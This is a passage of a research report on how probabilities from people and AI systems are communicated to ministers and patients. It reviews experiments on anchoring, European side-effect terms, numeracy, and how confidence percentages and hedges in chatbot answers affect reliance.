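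The available experiments suggest that words steer people at least as well as numbers do. In one experiment by Collins and Mandel, a financial adviser said that a stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially or had "about a 20% chance" of doing so. Participants thought the words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, and that the numbers conveyed a probability more clearly than a recommendation. Collins and Mandel conclude that experts should keep forecasts separate from advice, using numbers for the forecast and reasoned arguments for the advice. That would suit AI briefings well, because a minister could then accept the system's 30% estimate and reject its view on the depot.

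An adviser can also sound persuasive without changing what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or getting no advice. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and the chatbots did supply more facts. Donations did not differ between the three groups. The experiment didn't compare figures with words, and giving to charity is a very different decision from boarding a ship, but the result gives a reason not to infer an adviser's influence from ratings of how convincing they sound.

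### Anchoring on a figure

Anchoring is a more specific worry, and researchers can measure it. In the usual experiment, a person makes an initial estimate *I*, sees advice *A*, and gives a final estimate *F*. The weight on advice is the share of the distance that she moved:

weight = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

A weight of 0 means the minister ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Suppose she believes the ceasefire has a 45% chance of collapsing, and the AI-written brief gives 25%. If she ends up at 35%, she has moved 10 of the 20 points, so the weight is 0.5. Her threshold for moving the depot is 30%, so she still moves it. She would leave it in place only if she gave the brief a weight above 0.75.

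A high weight on the system's figure can be right. If her estimates typically miss by 20 points and the system's by 10, and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate combination gives the system a weight of 20²/(20² + 10²), or 0.8. Her estimate then becomes 29%, and she should leave the depot alone. If the two are equally accurate, the weight should be 0.5. Anchoring does harm when the system's figure moves her estimate further than the figure's accuracy justifies, and nobody can judge that from the weight alone.

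People usually adjust their estimates too little in response to advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research that puts the average weight on outside advice at about 0.3. It also cites a study in which family doctors gave an AI system's cancer risk estimates a weight of about 0.54.

In one of the few experiments with working experts, 28 people trained in pathology estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they estimated them again, with an AI system's figure on the screen. Half the images came with a time limit. In the final estimates, the AI figure counted for nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate, and for more under time pressure. Accuracy improved overall, but about 7% of the time, an expert whose first estimate had been right changed it to a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI figure. More experienced people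 relied on the system less.

The AI system's figure may influence experts less than these results suggest. An expert who looks at an image a second time may improve her estimate without help, and if the AI system is also roughly right, she will move towards its figure whether or not she sees that figure. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that did the task twice without AI. The time-pressure result is harder to dismiss, and it matters for ministers, who rarely have much time.

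Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, ran a forecasting game that comes closer to a minister's situation. Their 69 participants forecast the outcome of city management tasks, saw figures labelled as coming from an organisation's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, and then forecast again. When participants saw figures from both AI systems, they gave their own first estimate only about a third of the weight in their second forecast. Two AI systems may share training data and make the same mistakes, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems.

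Liu and Sinchaisri's theory also shows how anchoring might tempt officials to distort their figures. Suppose a department believes the chance of a collapse is 35% and knows that the minister's own chatbot will give her a figure of 20%. If she averages the two figures she receives, the department can get her to 35% by writing 50%. In the game, this kind of adjustment reduced the average error but didn't eliminate it. But if the minister never asks the chatbot, she is left with 50%. The department also can't score such figures as forecasts, because they aren't its actual estimates.

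### Whether words anchor too

A probability word could anchor a reader in much the same way. If she takes "unlikely" to mean 15%, she may start from there and adjust too little. To calculate the word's weight as an anchor, researchers must first ask her what number it suggests, because the formula needs a value for *A*. There is little direct evidence on probability words as anchors.

Words probably anchor readers less strongly than numbers do, because readers give the same word different values and so are drawn towards different points. Some psychologists also think that people adjust away from a precise figure in smaller steps than from a round one. A minister might move from 71% to 68%, but from 70% to 60%, and she may move further still from a word. If so, a word would mislead her less than a number when the brief is wrong, but also inform her less when it is right.

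Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser suggest that a list of probability words may help writers by anchoring them away from extreme probabilities.

### Remedies and their measured effects

The most common advice is to write down one's own estimate before looking at the brief. This is good advice, but the recent experiments don't show how much it helps, because everyone in both the pathology study and the city management game estimated first. The experiments do show that an early estimate doesn't eliminate the influence of the AI figures, which still counted for half or more of the final answer in some conditions. Better evidence comes from the study by Tiwari and colleagues, in which AI models helped about twice as much when they hadn't seen the existing forecast first.

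The order of information in a brief affects how strongly a figure anchors readers' estimates. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made eight numerical estimates, seeing an anchor figure either before or after the background information. The researchers divided the distance between the estimate and the anchor by the distance between the true value and the anchor, so a lower ratio means a stronger pull. The ratio was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came last. If the true value is 40 and the anchor is 80, these ratios correspond to estimates of about 60 and 53. The paper reports an effect of 0.52 standard deviations, but its own averages and spreads imply nearly 0.8, so the exact size is uncertain.

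A brief could therefore give the evidence before the probability. But ministers often read only the opening lines, and it is better to risk anchoring them with a probability at the top than to put it where they won't read it. A system that talks to the minister directly can solve this more easily by summarising the evidence, asking for her estimate, and only then showing its own.

Training helps people who produce estimates. Friedman gave a random group of officials a short explanation of how overconfident their predecessors had been, which took an average of two minutes to read. Their Brier scores averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest, almost entirely because they gave less extreme answers. The improvement was modest, and even the trained group did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. Each person took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.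 The result also doesn't show that the same training would lead a minister to give an AI figure the right weight.

Allowing more time might also help, since the pathologists relied less on the AI figure when they had no time limit. Rounding the figure to the precision that the system's performance justifies removes a misleading cue with almost no loss of accuracy.

Writing down the first estimate is worthwhile even if it barely reduces anchoring, because it creates a record. If the minister's office keeps her first estimate, the system's figure, her final estimate and the outcome, it can work out after a hundred or so decisions how much weight she should have given the system's figures. She may find that she should have trusted the system more on elections and less on ceasefires.

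## Evidence from medicine on risk words, numbers and numeracy

Medicines sold in the European Union come with a leaflet that lists possible side effects and how often they occur. Most readers have no training in statistics, and they may refuse a useful drug if they misunderstand the leaflet. Partly for this reason, researchers have run more randomised comparisons of probability words and numbers in medicine than in any other field.

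The rules on consent also set a standard for judging the results. A patient who agrees to a treatment should understand its material risks. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. For drug trials, the Declaration of Helsinki, a set of ethical principles for medical research, requires researchers to inform each potential participant adequately about the expected benefits and the risks. Coyle and Gillies (2020) point out in *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* that the guidance doesn't explain how.

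By this standard, a leaflet works if the patient understands the risk, whether or not she takes the drug. Many of the experiments measured how willing people were to take a medicine, but greater willingness is an improvement only when it comes from better understanding.

### The European side-effect terms

In 1998 the European Commission published guidelines with a standard scale for side effects. The table sets its bands beside the meanings that members of the public gave the same words in studies pooled by Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*:

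| Term | Official band | Average reading | Range of individual readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| very common | 10% or more | 60% | 5 to 100% |
| common | 1 to 10% | 59% | 10 to 100% |
| uncommon | 0.1 to 1% | 18% | 0 to 90% |
| rare | 0.01 to 0.1% | 10% | 0 to 80% |
| very rare | below 0.01% | not pooled | not pooled |

Readers on average take "rare" to mean a probability a hundred times the top of the band the European Commission assigned to the word. They take "common" and "very common" to mean almost the same thing, although the Commission put them in different bands. *Risk communication in clinical trials* (Cheung, Wee and colleagues, 2010) reports that the Commission did not base the scale on how patients use the words.

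People might overestimate side effects in any format, so a fair test has to show some readers the word and others the number. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) pooled ten trials that did this. Participants read short drug leaflets that differed only in how they gave the frequency of side effects. People who read the word gave higher estimates than those who read the number, by 32 percentage points for "very common", 35 for "common", 11 for "uncommon" and 10 for "rare". The gap for "very common" varied a lot between trials, probably partly because they used different frequencies.

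People who saw numbers often gave inaccurate estimates too. In the trials that reported accuracy, only 9 to 50% of them gave the correct probability afterwards. Büchter and colleagues suggest that some had trouble with numbers and that others may have thought their own risk was above average. People in the second group would have given a different probability without misreading the number.

One of the trials involved 120 patients taking statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that patients told a side effect was "common" estimated its risk at 34% on average, compared with 8% for patients given the equivalent number. For "rare", the averages were 18% and 2%. "Rare" means at most 0.1%, so even the patients who saw the number overestimated that risk about twentyfold on average.

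Two groups of British researchers ran all ten trials and were mainly interested in the European terms. In nearly all the trials, they asked people to imagine that they needed the drug, and they never followed participants up. But the gaps are large, and newer studies by other researchers have found the same pattern.

### Bad words or a bad scale

"Common" may have failed because words are a poor way to express probabilities, or because the Commission assigned this word to the wrong probabilities. Few people would call something common if it happened to 3 people in 100.

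An American experiment on COVID-19 vaccines helps to separate these explanations. Rosen, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Association between Risk Communication Format and Perceived Risk of Adverse Events*, randomly gave 939 adults either words or percentages for the risks of the next dose. The word for headache, fatigue and fever was "common" in each case, but the published risks were very different:

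| Side effect | Published risk | Average estimate after "common" | Average estimate after the percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | 47% | 50% | 45% |
| Headache | 41% | 45% | 41% |
| Fever | 8% | 41% | 15% |

People took "common" to mean 40 to 50% whatever the side effect. This was about right for fatigue and headache, so the average estimate from people given the word was almost as accurate as that from people given the percentage. For fever, it was five times too high. The average error therefore depends on how closely a word's official meaning matches its ordinary one.

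Even where the averages were close, individual estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 29 points for the word and 17 for the percentage. A better scale would correct the average but leave much of this spread.

The middle of the ICD 203 intelligence scale matches ordinary usage better than the European scale does. The large overestimates in the drug trials are therefore weak evidence of how a minister would read "likely", but the variation among readers' estimates is a concern for any scale.

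The scale's words for very small probabilities are more worrying. In the vaccine experiment, participants read that the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, was either "rare" or 0.001205% (about 1 in 83,000). The median estimate was 2% among those who read the word and 0.001% among those who read the percentage. At least a quarter of those who read the percentage still answered 1% or more, so a figure with several zeros after the decimal point is also hard to use.

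A different word might not help, because English may have no common word that people reliably take to mean less than 5%. Büchter and colleagues cite a study in general practice in which the terms given the lowest probabilities were "rarely", at 7.5%, and "almost never", at 9.9%. A foreign ministry that watches for coups often deals with monthly probabilities of 1 or 2%, and it needs numbers to express them.

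### What patients do with the estimate

People who saw numbers were also more willing to take the medicine. Büchter and colleagues found a difference of 1.45 points on a six-point scale for "very common" side effects, 0.90 for "common" and 0.39 for "rare". These figures come from only five comparisons with 780 responses. Participants were about half a point more satisfied with numbers, and said the information affected their decision less.

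We would expect this if the format affects decisions mainly by changing people's estimates of the risk. Someone who thinks a drug has a 45% chance of making her sick has good reason to refuse it. If the real chance is 5%, the risk word has led her to a decision she wouldn't have made with the correct figure.

It is much less clear whether people behave differently outside an experiment. Yang and colleagues searched the literature up to July 2026 and found 27 studies of regulators' rules and templates for medicine information. None directly showed fewer medication errors, side effects, hospital admissions or deaths. Most tested whether people could find and understand information just after receiving it.

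In medicine, an inflated estimate of risk can also do harm by itself. *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions* (Smith, Webster and Rubin, 2020) found that words like "common" were associated with higher expectations of side effects than numbers were. Patients who expect side effects are more likely to report them later, sometimes even after taking a dummy pill. This is partly similar to foreign policy, where a government that overestimates the chance of an attack may mobilise and provoke one.

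### The Making Numbers Meaningful review

Making Numbers Meaningful is the newest large systematic review of experiments on how to present health numbers to patients and the public. It covers 316 articles on probabilities published up to 2020. The reviewers split each article into findings, one for each combination of reading task, pair of formats and outcome. They rated each finding's credibility and graded the evidence as strong, moderate, weak or insufficient.

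Most of the results on words and numbers come from *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), which covers tasks where people read one probability at a time. The result on recall comes from Part 1 (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025).

| Outcome | Findings | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How probable or worrying the event seems, with the European terms | 12 | Higher with words | Strong |
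| How probable or worrying the event seems, with other terms | 6 | Differs, in a direction that depends on the term | Strong |
| What people intend to do | 10 | Words had more influence in 8, no difference in 2 | Strong |
| Which format people prefer | 13 | Numbers, or both together, in 8; no difference in 3; words in 2 | Moderate |
| Telling probabilities apart | 1 | Better with a number added to the word | Weak |
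| Recall after four months | 1 | No difference | Insufficient |
| Trust in the information | 0 | None | None |

Some of these grades seem too high. Of the six findings on other terms, two showed no difference between words and numbers, and the other four conflicted with one another. The paper's abstract also seems more cautious than its tables. It describes the evidence on preferences as weak, and omits words and numbers from its list of formats with moderate or strong evidence of an effect on behaviour or intentions. Several of the findings on intentions were based on the European terms, so it is unclear whether better-chosen words would have the same effect.

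The gaps in the review's evidence matter as much as the grades it gave. A minister with a decision threshold has to compare two probabilities and often do arithmetic with them. The review found one study that compared words with numbers for identifying the largest of several probabilities, and one for calculation. It found none on trust, although officials often worry that a precise figure will look either too authoritative or not credible. The evidence for using numbers in medicine therefore comes mainly from studies of how large a risk seems to people and what they say they would do.

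*How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025), an editorial about the project, concludes that no format is best for every purpose. For example, telling people that a risk factor doubles their risk affects their intentions more than giving them the probabilities with and without that factor, but people do basic calculations more accurately with the two probabilities.

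In 1995, British media reports and warning letters to doctors stated that newer contraceptive pills increased the risk of blood clots by 100%, without giving the absolute increase. Many women stopped taking the pill, and the scare led to many unwanted pregnancies and abortions. According to Büchter and colleagues, the absolute increase was 0.014%, or about 1 woman in 7,000. An AI system that reports that the risk of a coup has doubled should also give the absolute change, such as from 1% to 2%.

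### Consent to join a drug trial

People deciding whether to join a drug trial face more uncertainty than ordinary patients, because researchers run trials to find out what a drug does. In 2006, six volunteers at Northwick Park Hospital in London suffered life-threatening immune reactions in an early trial of a new drug. The Royal Statistical Society set up a working party on how to improve trials that give a drug to people for the first time. One of its recommendations, which Cheung and colleagues quote, was to use numbers more often, and words less, to describe risks.

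This recommendation addresses a problem closer to policy forecasting than most medical evidence does. The statisticians wanted numbers even though there are no data on how often a drug harms people before its first human trial. Any probability has to come from animal studies, similar drugs and expert judgment, much as the probability of a coup comes from comparable countries and an analyst's knowledge of the country in question.

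The trial evidence is mixed. In 2006, Berry and Hochhauser asked 96 people to imagine joining a trial of a drug for a serious skin condition. Half read the European terms alone, and half read the terms with their numeric ranges. Coyle and Gillies report that the people who read only words estimated the side effects to be about three times as probable as the other group did. The words-only group also thought the drug would threaten their health more, expected less benefit from taking part and were less willing to join. The two booklets differed only in how they described the side effects, so frightening words seem to have made people view the whole trial more negatively.

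Cheung and colleagues found no such effect on willingness. They described a painkiller trial to 240 cancer and arthritis patients in Singapore, using frequencies such as "1 in 200", percentages, or the European terms. The share willing to join was 35% with frequencies, 33% with percentages and 36% with words. Everyone then saw a second card with all three formats, and willingness rose in every group, to between 44% and 51%. The fuller information may have reassured people, or some may have agreed because the researchers had asked again. With about 80 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference between formats.

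When asked to choose a European term for 1 in 200, 45% of the Singapore patients picked "common" and only 29% picked the official answer, "uncommon".

A warning that gives no probability can mislead readers more than a vague word does. Coyle and Gillies describe a study in which 584 people read a consent form for a motor neurone disease trial. The form said either that there was a "very small chance" of benefit or that benefit was not guaranteed. People who read the second version gave significantly higher estimates of their chance of improving. AI systems often add disclaimers of this kind, and a minister who reads that "there is no guarantee the ceasefire will hold" may well conclude that it probably will.

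### How researchers measure numeracy

Many doctors avoid numbers because they think patients can't use them. Andreadis and colleagues cite a survey in which about 35% of obstetricians and gynaecologists said they routinely used numbers when discussing screening tests. In another study, family doctors used numbers or charts to describe heart risk in 27% of visits.

The doctors are right that many people find numbers hard. Researchers usually measure numeracy with a short test of sums and conversions, although some questionnaires have people rate their own skill with numbers. In one typical test question, people choose the largest risk of getting a disease from 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. According to *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design decision aids for patients, a quarter of American adults in a national survey could not answer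 it. About 30% could not turn 20 in 100 into a percentage, 40% could not say what 1% of 1,000 is, and about 75% could not turn 1 in 1,000 into a percentage (it is 0.1%).

According to the same guide, less numerate people tend to overestimate risks. They also react less to the difference between a large risk and a small one, especially when they see several numbers at once, and their mood and the labels attached to a result influence them more. They are more prone to denominator neglect, which means focusing on the "3" in "3 in 100" and paying too little attention to the "100", so they may find 30 in 1,000 more alarming than 3 in 100.

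### Percentages and frequencies

Choosing a numeric format that people find easier may help. The Making Numbers Meaningful review found strong evidence that 5% and 5 in 100 seem equally probable to people, and that "1 in 20" seems more probable than either, although all three mean the same. People also find it hard to compare risks in the "1 in" form, so a brief should not put "1 in 20" next to "8%".

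Advice on accessible leaflets usually favours frequencies. *Recommendations for developing accessible patient information leaflets for clinical trials* suggests writing that 3 out of 100 people had a side effect and 97 out of 100 did not. Giving both numbers makes readers less likely to focus on whichever outcome comes to mind first, so it is also a simple way to address directionality.

In one large study, people remembered a cancer risk best as a whole number, and less well with each added decimal place. They most trusted percentages with no more than one decimal place. This is more direct evidence about probabilities than the experiments on distances and prices, in which precise answers looked more credible. It doesn't show how readers would see 73% next to 70%, since both are whole numbers.

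Frequencies have a clearer advantage when the reader has to combine several probabilities. Suppose 1% of the ships in a region carry banned cargo. An AI system flags 90% of those ships, and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If the system flags a ship, how likely is it to be carrying banned cargo? Many people would answer something near 90%. The same information is easier to use as counts:

- Of 1,000 ships, 10 carry banned cargo, and the system flags 9 of them.
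- Of the other 990, the system flags about 50.
- So about 59 ships have a flag, and 9 of those carry banned cargo, which is about 15%.

Researchers call these counts natural frequencies. Ancker and colleagues reserve the term for sets of counts like this one, all taken from the same group, but other researchers use it for any statement like "3 in 100". The two uses cause confusion when people cite evidence that natural frequencies help. According to Cheung and colleagues, there is strong evidence that frequencies help people do the mathematics correctly. Ancker and colleagues found conflicting results about which numeric format best helps people identify or remember a single probability.

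### Whether words help less numerate readers

If a quarter of adults can't rank 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, words might serve them better, and some evidence supports this. *Exploring consumer opinions on the presentation of side‐effects information*, an Australian study, found that many consumers could get no meaning from numerical side-effect information, and more of them preferred to do without it. In Singapore, patients with more education preferred frequencies more strongly, while those with primary schooling or less showed no clear preference for any format, though there were only 29 patients in that group.

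Patients can also misunderstand numbers more often than words. Coyle and Gillies describe a 1990 study in which a third of 50 patients could not identify what "unlikely" meant in a consent form, and 54% misunderstood a statement that a cancer responds to radiation in 10% of cases. Some may have thought that each tumour shrinks by 10%. If so, the remedy is to state what the percentage counts, as in "the tumour shrinks in 10 of every 100 patients".

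Most patients nevertheless want numbers. In 10 of the 12 groups that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, a majority preferred numbers, alone or with words. The exceptions were a group of parents in a study of newborn care and a group of women treated for breast cancer, where just over half preferred words. Preferences vary enough that a system talking to one person could ask which she prefers.

The consent standard depends on what people understand rather than what they prefer. In *Numbers matter to informed patient choices* (2014), Ellen Peters and colleagues described the side effects of a cholesterol drug to 905 adults, with or without numbers. Numbers improved understanding of the risks among both less and more numerate people.

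This result makes sense because a person who reads "rare" still has to estimate how often the event happens, and weak numeracy makes that harder too. The experiment is good evidence that words alone leave less numerate readers worse informed, even if words make them more comfortable.

### From patients to ministers

Making Numbers Meaningful excluded studies of professional audiences and studies on topics other than health, so its results cannot be assumed to apply to ministers. Patients and policymakers differ in several ways that affect how relevant the evidence is.

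A side-effect figure usually comes from counting. If 3 of 100 patients in a trial had a headache, "3 in 100" describes something that happened. A 3% chance that a particular government falls this month is a degree of belief about a single event. Writing it as "3 in 100" may make it look like a count, even though there is no obvious group of 100 cases to count.

An AI system with a good record can answer that question. If its vendor or the ministry has kept its past forecasts, the brief can state that the system gives the ceasefire a 30% chance of collapsing, and that 33 of the last 100 events it gave a 30% chance happened. The second figure is an observed frequency, like the one in a drug leaflet. But it describes the system's forecasts as a group, and the ceasefire may be unusual among them.

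Most side effects in the drug trials affected fewer than one person in five, while key judgments in an intelligence brief often have probabilities between 20% and 80%. The trials are therefore most relevant to warnings of rare events. The studies of climate readers and intelligence analysts are better evidence for the middle of the scale, and they also found that people disagree widely about what probability words mean.

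Of the medical findings, those about effects on decisions transfer least to policymakers. A patient who overestimates the risk of a side effect tends to refuse the drug, whereas a minister who overestimates the chance of a collapse tends to act, by moving the depot. The same error can therefore make the patient too passive and the minister too active. Patients may also fear for their own bodies, while a minister mostly decides for other people and has to defend the decision afterwards. That may make her calmer about the figures or more anxious to avoid blame, but we can't tell which from the medical trials.

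Ministers also have staff who can tell them what "unlikely" means on the agency's scale or work out a percentage, whereas a patient often reads the leaflet alone at home. A minister who puts her question straight to a chatbot does not have that help, so her position is much like the patient's and the medical evidence applies to her more directly.

### How numerate politicians are

There is little direct evidence on how well policymakers understand probabilities. The best-known evidence comes from the Royal Statistical Society, which asked British members of parliament for the probability of getting two heads from two tosses of a coin. Two heads is one of four equally likely results, so the answer is 25%. In results published in 2012, 40% of 97 members got it right. When the society repeated the question about ten years later, 52% of 101 members got it right. A common wrong answer in the second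 survey was 50%.

These results are weaker evidence against reporting numbers than they might seem, because the question tests whether someone can combine two probabilities. A minister who gets it wrong may still see that 41% is above her threshold of 35%, and a word wouldn't help her with the calculation either. Few studies have measured the numeracy of the civil servants, officers and advisers who read briefs.

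In the hostage scenario from the War College experiment, officials had to multiply two percentages to see that the rescue had only about an even chance of success. A member of parliament who answered 50% to the coin question might not think to do that, so the brief should state the combined probability.

Sometimes even a perfectly numerate minister can't work out the probability she needs from the ones she is given. An AI system may report a 30% chance that the ceasefire collapses and a 40% chance that the only road to the depot closes. If she plans to wait for a collapse before sending the trucks, she needs to know the chance that both happen. That would be 12% if the two events were unrelated, but renewed fighting is the most likely reason for the road to close, so it could be as high as 30%.

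## Experiments on AI advice given in words and in percentages

Earlier experiments used climate reports, drug leaflets and hostage scenarios, and did not attribute the probabilities to an AI system. Readers may treat a chatbot's "likely" or "70%" differently, because they know less about where it came from. Most experiments on how people respond to probabilities from AI use the system's confidence in its answers, not forecasts.

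### How to tell whether a format helps

Many of these studies ask people how much they trust the system. Trust alone is the wrong measure, because a minister who trusts a system more will tend to follow its advice more, whether it is right or wrong. A good format makes her follow right advice more often than wrong advice.

In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes, first alone and then with an AI system's suggestion. They followed bad advice about as readily as good advice. People who started with a wrong answer corrected it 42% of the time when the system was right (200 of 481 cases), and people who started with the right answer abandoned it 46% of the time when the system was wrong (94 of 203).

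Researchers call following wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) found that more trust increases over-reliance and reduces under-reliance. Doctors diagnosed 30 cases, first alone and then after seeing a simulated AI system's diagnosis with its confidence as a percentage. After each case, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the system. In cases where they had first disagreed with the system, doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. The doctors' general trust in the system influenced their decisions even though its percentages were perfectly calibrated.

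A forecast needs a different test, because one outcome isn't enough to judge a 30% forecast right or wrong. The test should measure whether the format leads the minister to decisions with better outcomes over many cases. Hardly any studies of AI advice have done this.

### Labels, percentages and phrases compared

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, compared words with percentages directly. It began with interviews of eight American chatbot users, all under 30. They all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, and most preferred a percentage to "high" or "low" because it seemed more exact.

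The researchers then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Of these, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health advice, and 77% said the same about legal advice. Yet asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways they checked an answer. They more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources.

In the experiment, each of 5,151 American adults saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, which was either right or wrong. It explained how to care for a snake plant, solved a physics problem, or gave the dose of a blood-pressure drug. One group saw the answer alone. The others also saw one of the following:

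- a label giving high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the chatbot's sources
- source icons with a confidence phrase, such as "Plant experts agree" or a suggestion to double-check

Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot on five-point scales. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

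Initial trust was lowest among people who saw percentages and highest among those who saw plain labels, but the gap was only 0.13 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person from the label group would be more trusting than one from the percentage group about 54% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no indicator.

Low trust may be a reasonable response to the percentages. Some of the people in that group saw 30%, which implies that the answer is probably wrong, while "low confidence" is vaguer. People also paid little attention to the level of confidence in any format, which is more worrying. On average, they rated answers marked as high confidence 3.77 for accuracy and those marked as low confidence 3.62. The gap was not significantly larger for percentages than for words, although anyone who took the percentages at face value would have rated an 85% answer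 far above a 30% one.

The experiment couldn't show whether any format helps people spot errors, because Warren and colleagues attached high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike. Participants were poor at spotting errors on their own, rating right answers 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63.

Once people knew whether the answer was right, the format no longer had a significant effect on trust. Correctness now made a difference of 1.9 standard deviations. Trust fell by an average of 1.42 points after a wrong answer and rose by 0.45 after a right one. This is little help to a minister, who won't learn the outcome right away as the participants did. She has to decide about the depot before she knows whether the ceasefire held.

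Confident errors damaged trust the most, so Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable. But the extra damage, though statistically significant, was tiny, and some of it may have occurred because people already trusted confident answers more. A system that understated its confidence to protect its reputation would also be miscalibrated.

### What "85% confident" means to readers

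The interviews suggest one reason people made so little use of the figures. Some participants took a confidence percentage to be the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between these interpretations during their interview. They show that a percentage can be as ambiguous as a word, but eight interviews are too few to show how common each interpretation is.

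Suppose the report on the Chinese ship had included the note "85% confident". An officer who read this as "probably correct" would see a 15% chance that the cargo was something else, and would want someone to recheck the manifest. If he read it as "mostly accurate", he might expect a wrong date or quantity but still believe the main claim. If he read it as "already checked", he would see no reason to recheck the manifest.

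Warren and colleagues recommend explaining what a score represents and how the system produced it. In a brief, the simplest way to do this is to attach the percentage to a claim, as in "there is an 85% chance that the cargo includes weapons components", and to state separately whether anyone has checked the claim.

### Hedging and reliance

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an AI's answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that opened with different phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", 84% for "It's most likely" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All the rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be chance.

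These rates show that hedges reduce reliance, but not whether they reduce it in the right cases. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this question in *I'm Not Sure, But…* with 404 American crowdworkers. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Most also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot search chatbot, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. In two groups, half of these answers opened with a hedge. One group saw hedges in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…"), and the other saw them in an impersonal form ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…").

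| Group | Gave the AI's answer when it was right | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers, no hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 points |
| AI answers, impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 59.9% | 28.8 points |
| AI answers, first-person hedges | 90.2% | 52.2% | 38.0 points |
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 35.3% | 42.6 points |

The people in the last row never saw the AI's answers, so their figures show how often people reach the same answers on their own. This group did best, but the chatbot was wrong half the time, more often than most real systems.

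In the planned analysis, first-person hedges significantly raised overall accuracy, from 64% to 73%. An exploratory analysis found that they made people much better at rejecting wrong answers without making them reject more right ones. The hedges also reduced people's wish to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, so a researcher who measured only trust would have picked the format that led to lower accuracy.

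Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no clue that an answer was wrong. The hedges still helped because they prompted people to check, which exposes wrong answers and confirms right ones. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

This benefit should also apply to questions about present facts, such as what a ship is carrying. It applies less well to forecasts, because the minister can't look up whether the ceasefire will hold. She can ask about the evidence, but if the hedges appear at random, they will mostly make her discount good and bad forecasts equally. Kim and colleagues advise regulators to wait for more research before imposing blanket requirements on how AI systems express uncertainty.

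Xu, Song and Lee (2025), in *Confronting verbalized uncertainty*, varied how much uncertainty an AI system expressed in words while helping 156 participants play Codenames, a word-guessing game. Medium uncertainty led to higher trust, satisfaction and performance than high or low uncertainty, whether or not the system was accurate. Always expressing medium uncertainty would still be a poor rule for briefings, because a minister couldn't tell from the wording which claims were weak.

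The length of an answer also affects how much people believe it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to judge AI answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. They measured a calibration gap, the difference between people's confidence in an answer and the model's internal confidence. They also measured a discrimination gap, the difference between how well people's confidence and the model's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, even though the extra length did not improve accuracy.

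Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. So words can help people tell good answers from bad ones when the wording is based on something informative. The result on length gives ministries a reason to be wary of polished two-page assessments, because a "likely" at the end of one may seem better founded than the same word on its own, even if the system had no more evidence for it.

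### Hedges in other languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied how the effect of confident wording varies between languages. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, and gave them hard geography questions in English and in the other language. Participants saw only the opening of an AI answer, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The researchers also measured how often models were wrong when they used confident wording on exam questions. These are the results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model:

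| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rely on a confidently worded answer | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
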